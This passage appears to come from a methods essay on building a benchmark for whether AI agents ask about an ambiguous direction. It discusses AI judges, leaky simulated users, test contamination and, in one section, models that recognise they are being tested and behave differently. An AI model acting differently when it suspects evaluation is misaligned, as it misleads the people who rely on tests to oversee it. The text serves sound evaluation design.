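A program can score most of the runs by comparing the retention period before and after. It can also check that the other settings haven't changed, as *SMH-Bench* does for household devices. The program should read the record of the agent's actions too. If an agent sets the period to 60 days and then back to 90, the server may have deleted logs in between, and the final setting won't show this.

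Some results need an AI judge. A program can count the words in a report but can't decide whether the report has become clearer, and it may struggle to recognise whether an agent's message asks about direction. Judges can be reliable when the question is narrow. *SMH-Bench* used GPT-5 to assess written answers and requests for clarification, and human experts agreed with it in 98% of 200 cases. Ji and colleagues used a judge to classify runs in which an agent took no action. It agreed with a human annotator in 85 of 100 cases, and the annotator found seven of the other 15 unclear.

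Broad ratings are less dependable. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had a model rate the same papers repeatedly and found that a single rating had a reliability of 0.417. The paper counts anything below 0.5 as poor. So "Does this message ask whether the period should be longer or shorter?" is a better question for a judge than "How well did the agent handle the request?"

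The judge shouldn't see the intended direction or which version the model received, since either could influence its decision. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge saw only the model's response. It judged each response three times with differently worded instructions, and remaining disagreements went to a panel of judges.

Where both methods are possible, checking the system is safer than relying on a judge. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared the two on conversations about phone problems, in which a language model played the customer. In 54 conversations, the record showed that the simulated customer had not taken an action the task required. The judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of those.

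### Simulated users who give away the answer

A simulated user may reveal information that nobody asked for. In one of Jain and Sandhu's examples, the simulated customer volunteers his name and phone number in his first message, although the agent's task included finding them out.

Such leaks barely affect the usual scores. In Jain and Sandhu's study, they were the most common fault among simulated users but lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. In successful conversations, they were also associated with about one fewer tool call and 0.26 fewer questions. The drop in questions would be a serious problem for a direction test, which measures whether the agent asks. If the simulated user says "We need the older logs" before the agent has asked anything, the open version of the request becomes a version with a deciding context.

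The choice of simulated user also affects test results more generally. When Jain and Sandhu changed only the model playing the user, the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a similar change moved the success rate by nearly 9 points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give complete information at the start.

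Better design can reduce these problems. Reviewers of *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found only four incorrect replies among 312. *MultiVerse* (2026) limits its simulated user to answering direct questions from a short list of hidden facts. It cites an earlier benchmark in which errors occurred in 40% to 47% of conversations with an inherited simulated user, but in 16% with a more constrained one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a judge records whether the assistant had asked for the details in each reply. The assistant had asked for nearly all of them, either specifically or by raising the topic.

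The direction test can avoid most of the problem because the user has only one fact to reveal. A judge decides whether the agent has asked about the direction. If it has, a program sends a fixed reply, either "Longer, please" or "Shorter, please". If the agent asks something generic, such as "Can you give me more details?", the program replies "What do you need to know?" *ClarEval* (2026) similarly gives no specific answer to generic questions. A fixed reply also can't favour one agent over another. All four sets of checks in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) failed to detect that kind of bias.

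Fixed replies don't show how an agent copes with real people, who may answer vaguely or ignore a question. Testing that would require a smaller study with human users.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Short, tidy requests with one missing detail look like test items, and a model trained on many such items may ask a clarifying question only because of this resemblance. It would then ask more often in the test than in normal use.

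The design gives some protection, because asking is correct in only one of the five versions. A model that asks whenever it suspects a test will have a high needless asking rate. But a model could also be more careful in general during a test, and the scores wouldn't show this.

More realistic items would improve the test. Zhang and colleagues kept about 5% of over 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant. Builders of the direction test could likewise take their wording from real requests, with users' permission, and place each one among ordinary tasks, such as restarting a service or finding a file. They could also compare the results with the model's behaviour in normal use. Zhang and colleagues report that seven models asked a question after fewer than 11% of underspecified requests from real users. If a model asked about most of the open versions in the test but rarely asked real users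 in similar situations, the test would poorly predict its normal behaviour.

If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can search the reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are good evidence that the model recognised the test, but their absence is weak evidence that it didn't.

### Items that leak into training data

If the test is public, later models may learn from its items. The five versions limit how much this helps them. A model that remembered that "change the log retention period" goes with "120 days" would be right in up contexts and wrong in down contexts. But a model that had memorised the sentences about the auditors and the disk could get both right without any inference.

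Builders should therefore publish half of the items and keep the other half private, assigning them at random so that neither half is harder. Suppose a new model gets the direction wrong on 10% of 200 public items and 20% of 200 private ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so this 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the public items have leaked. A 3-point gap could easily be chance.

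Developers who train a model to infer directions need to separate their training and test items in a similar way. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* acknowledges that its public record documents no check for overlap between its 1,063 training prompts and its test prompts. Looking for identical sentences wouldn't be enough for the direction test. "The auditors keep asking for logs we've just deleted" and "Our accountants always want records from the week before the cut-off" use different words but give the same clue. If one is in the training set, the other should be too, and the test should use situations the model hasn't practised on.
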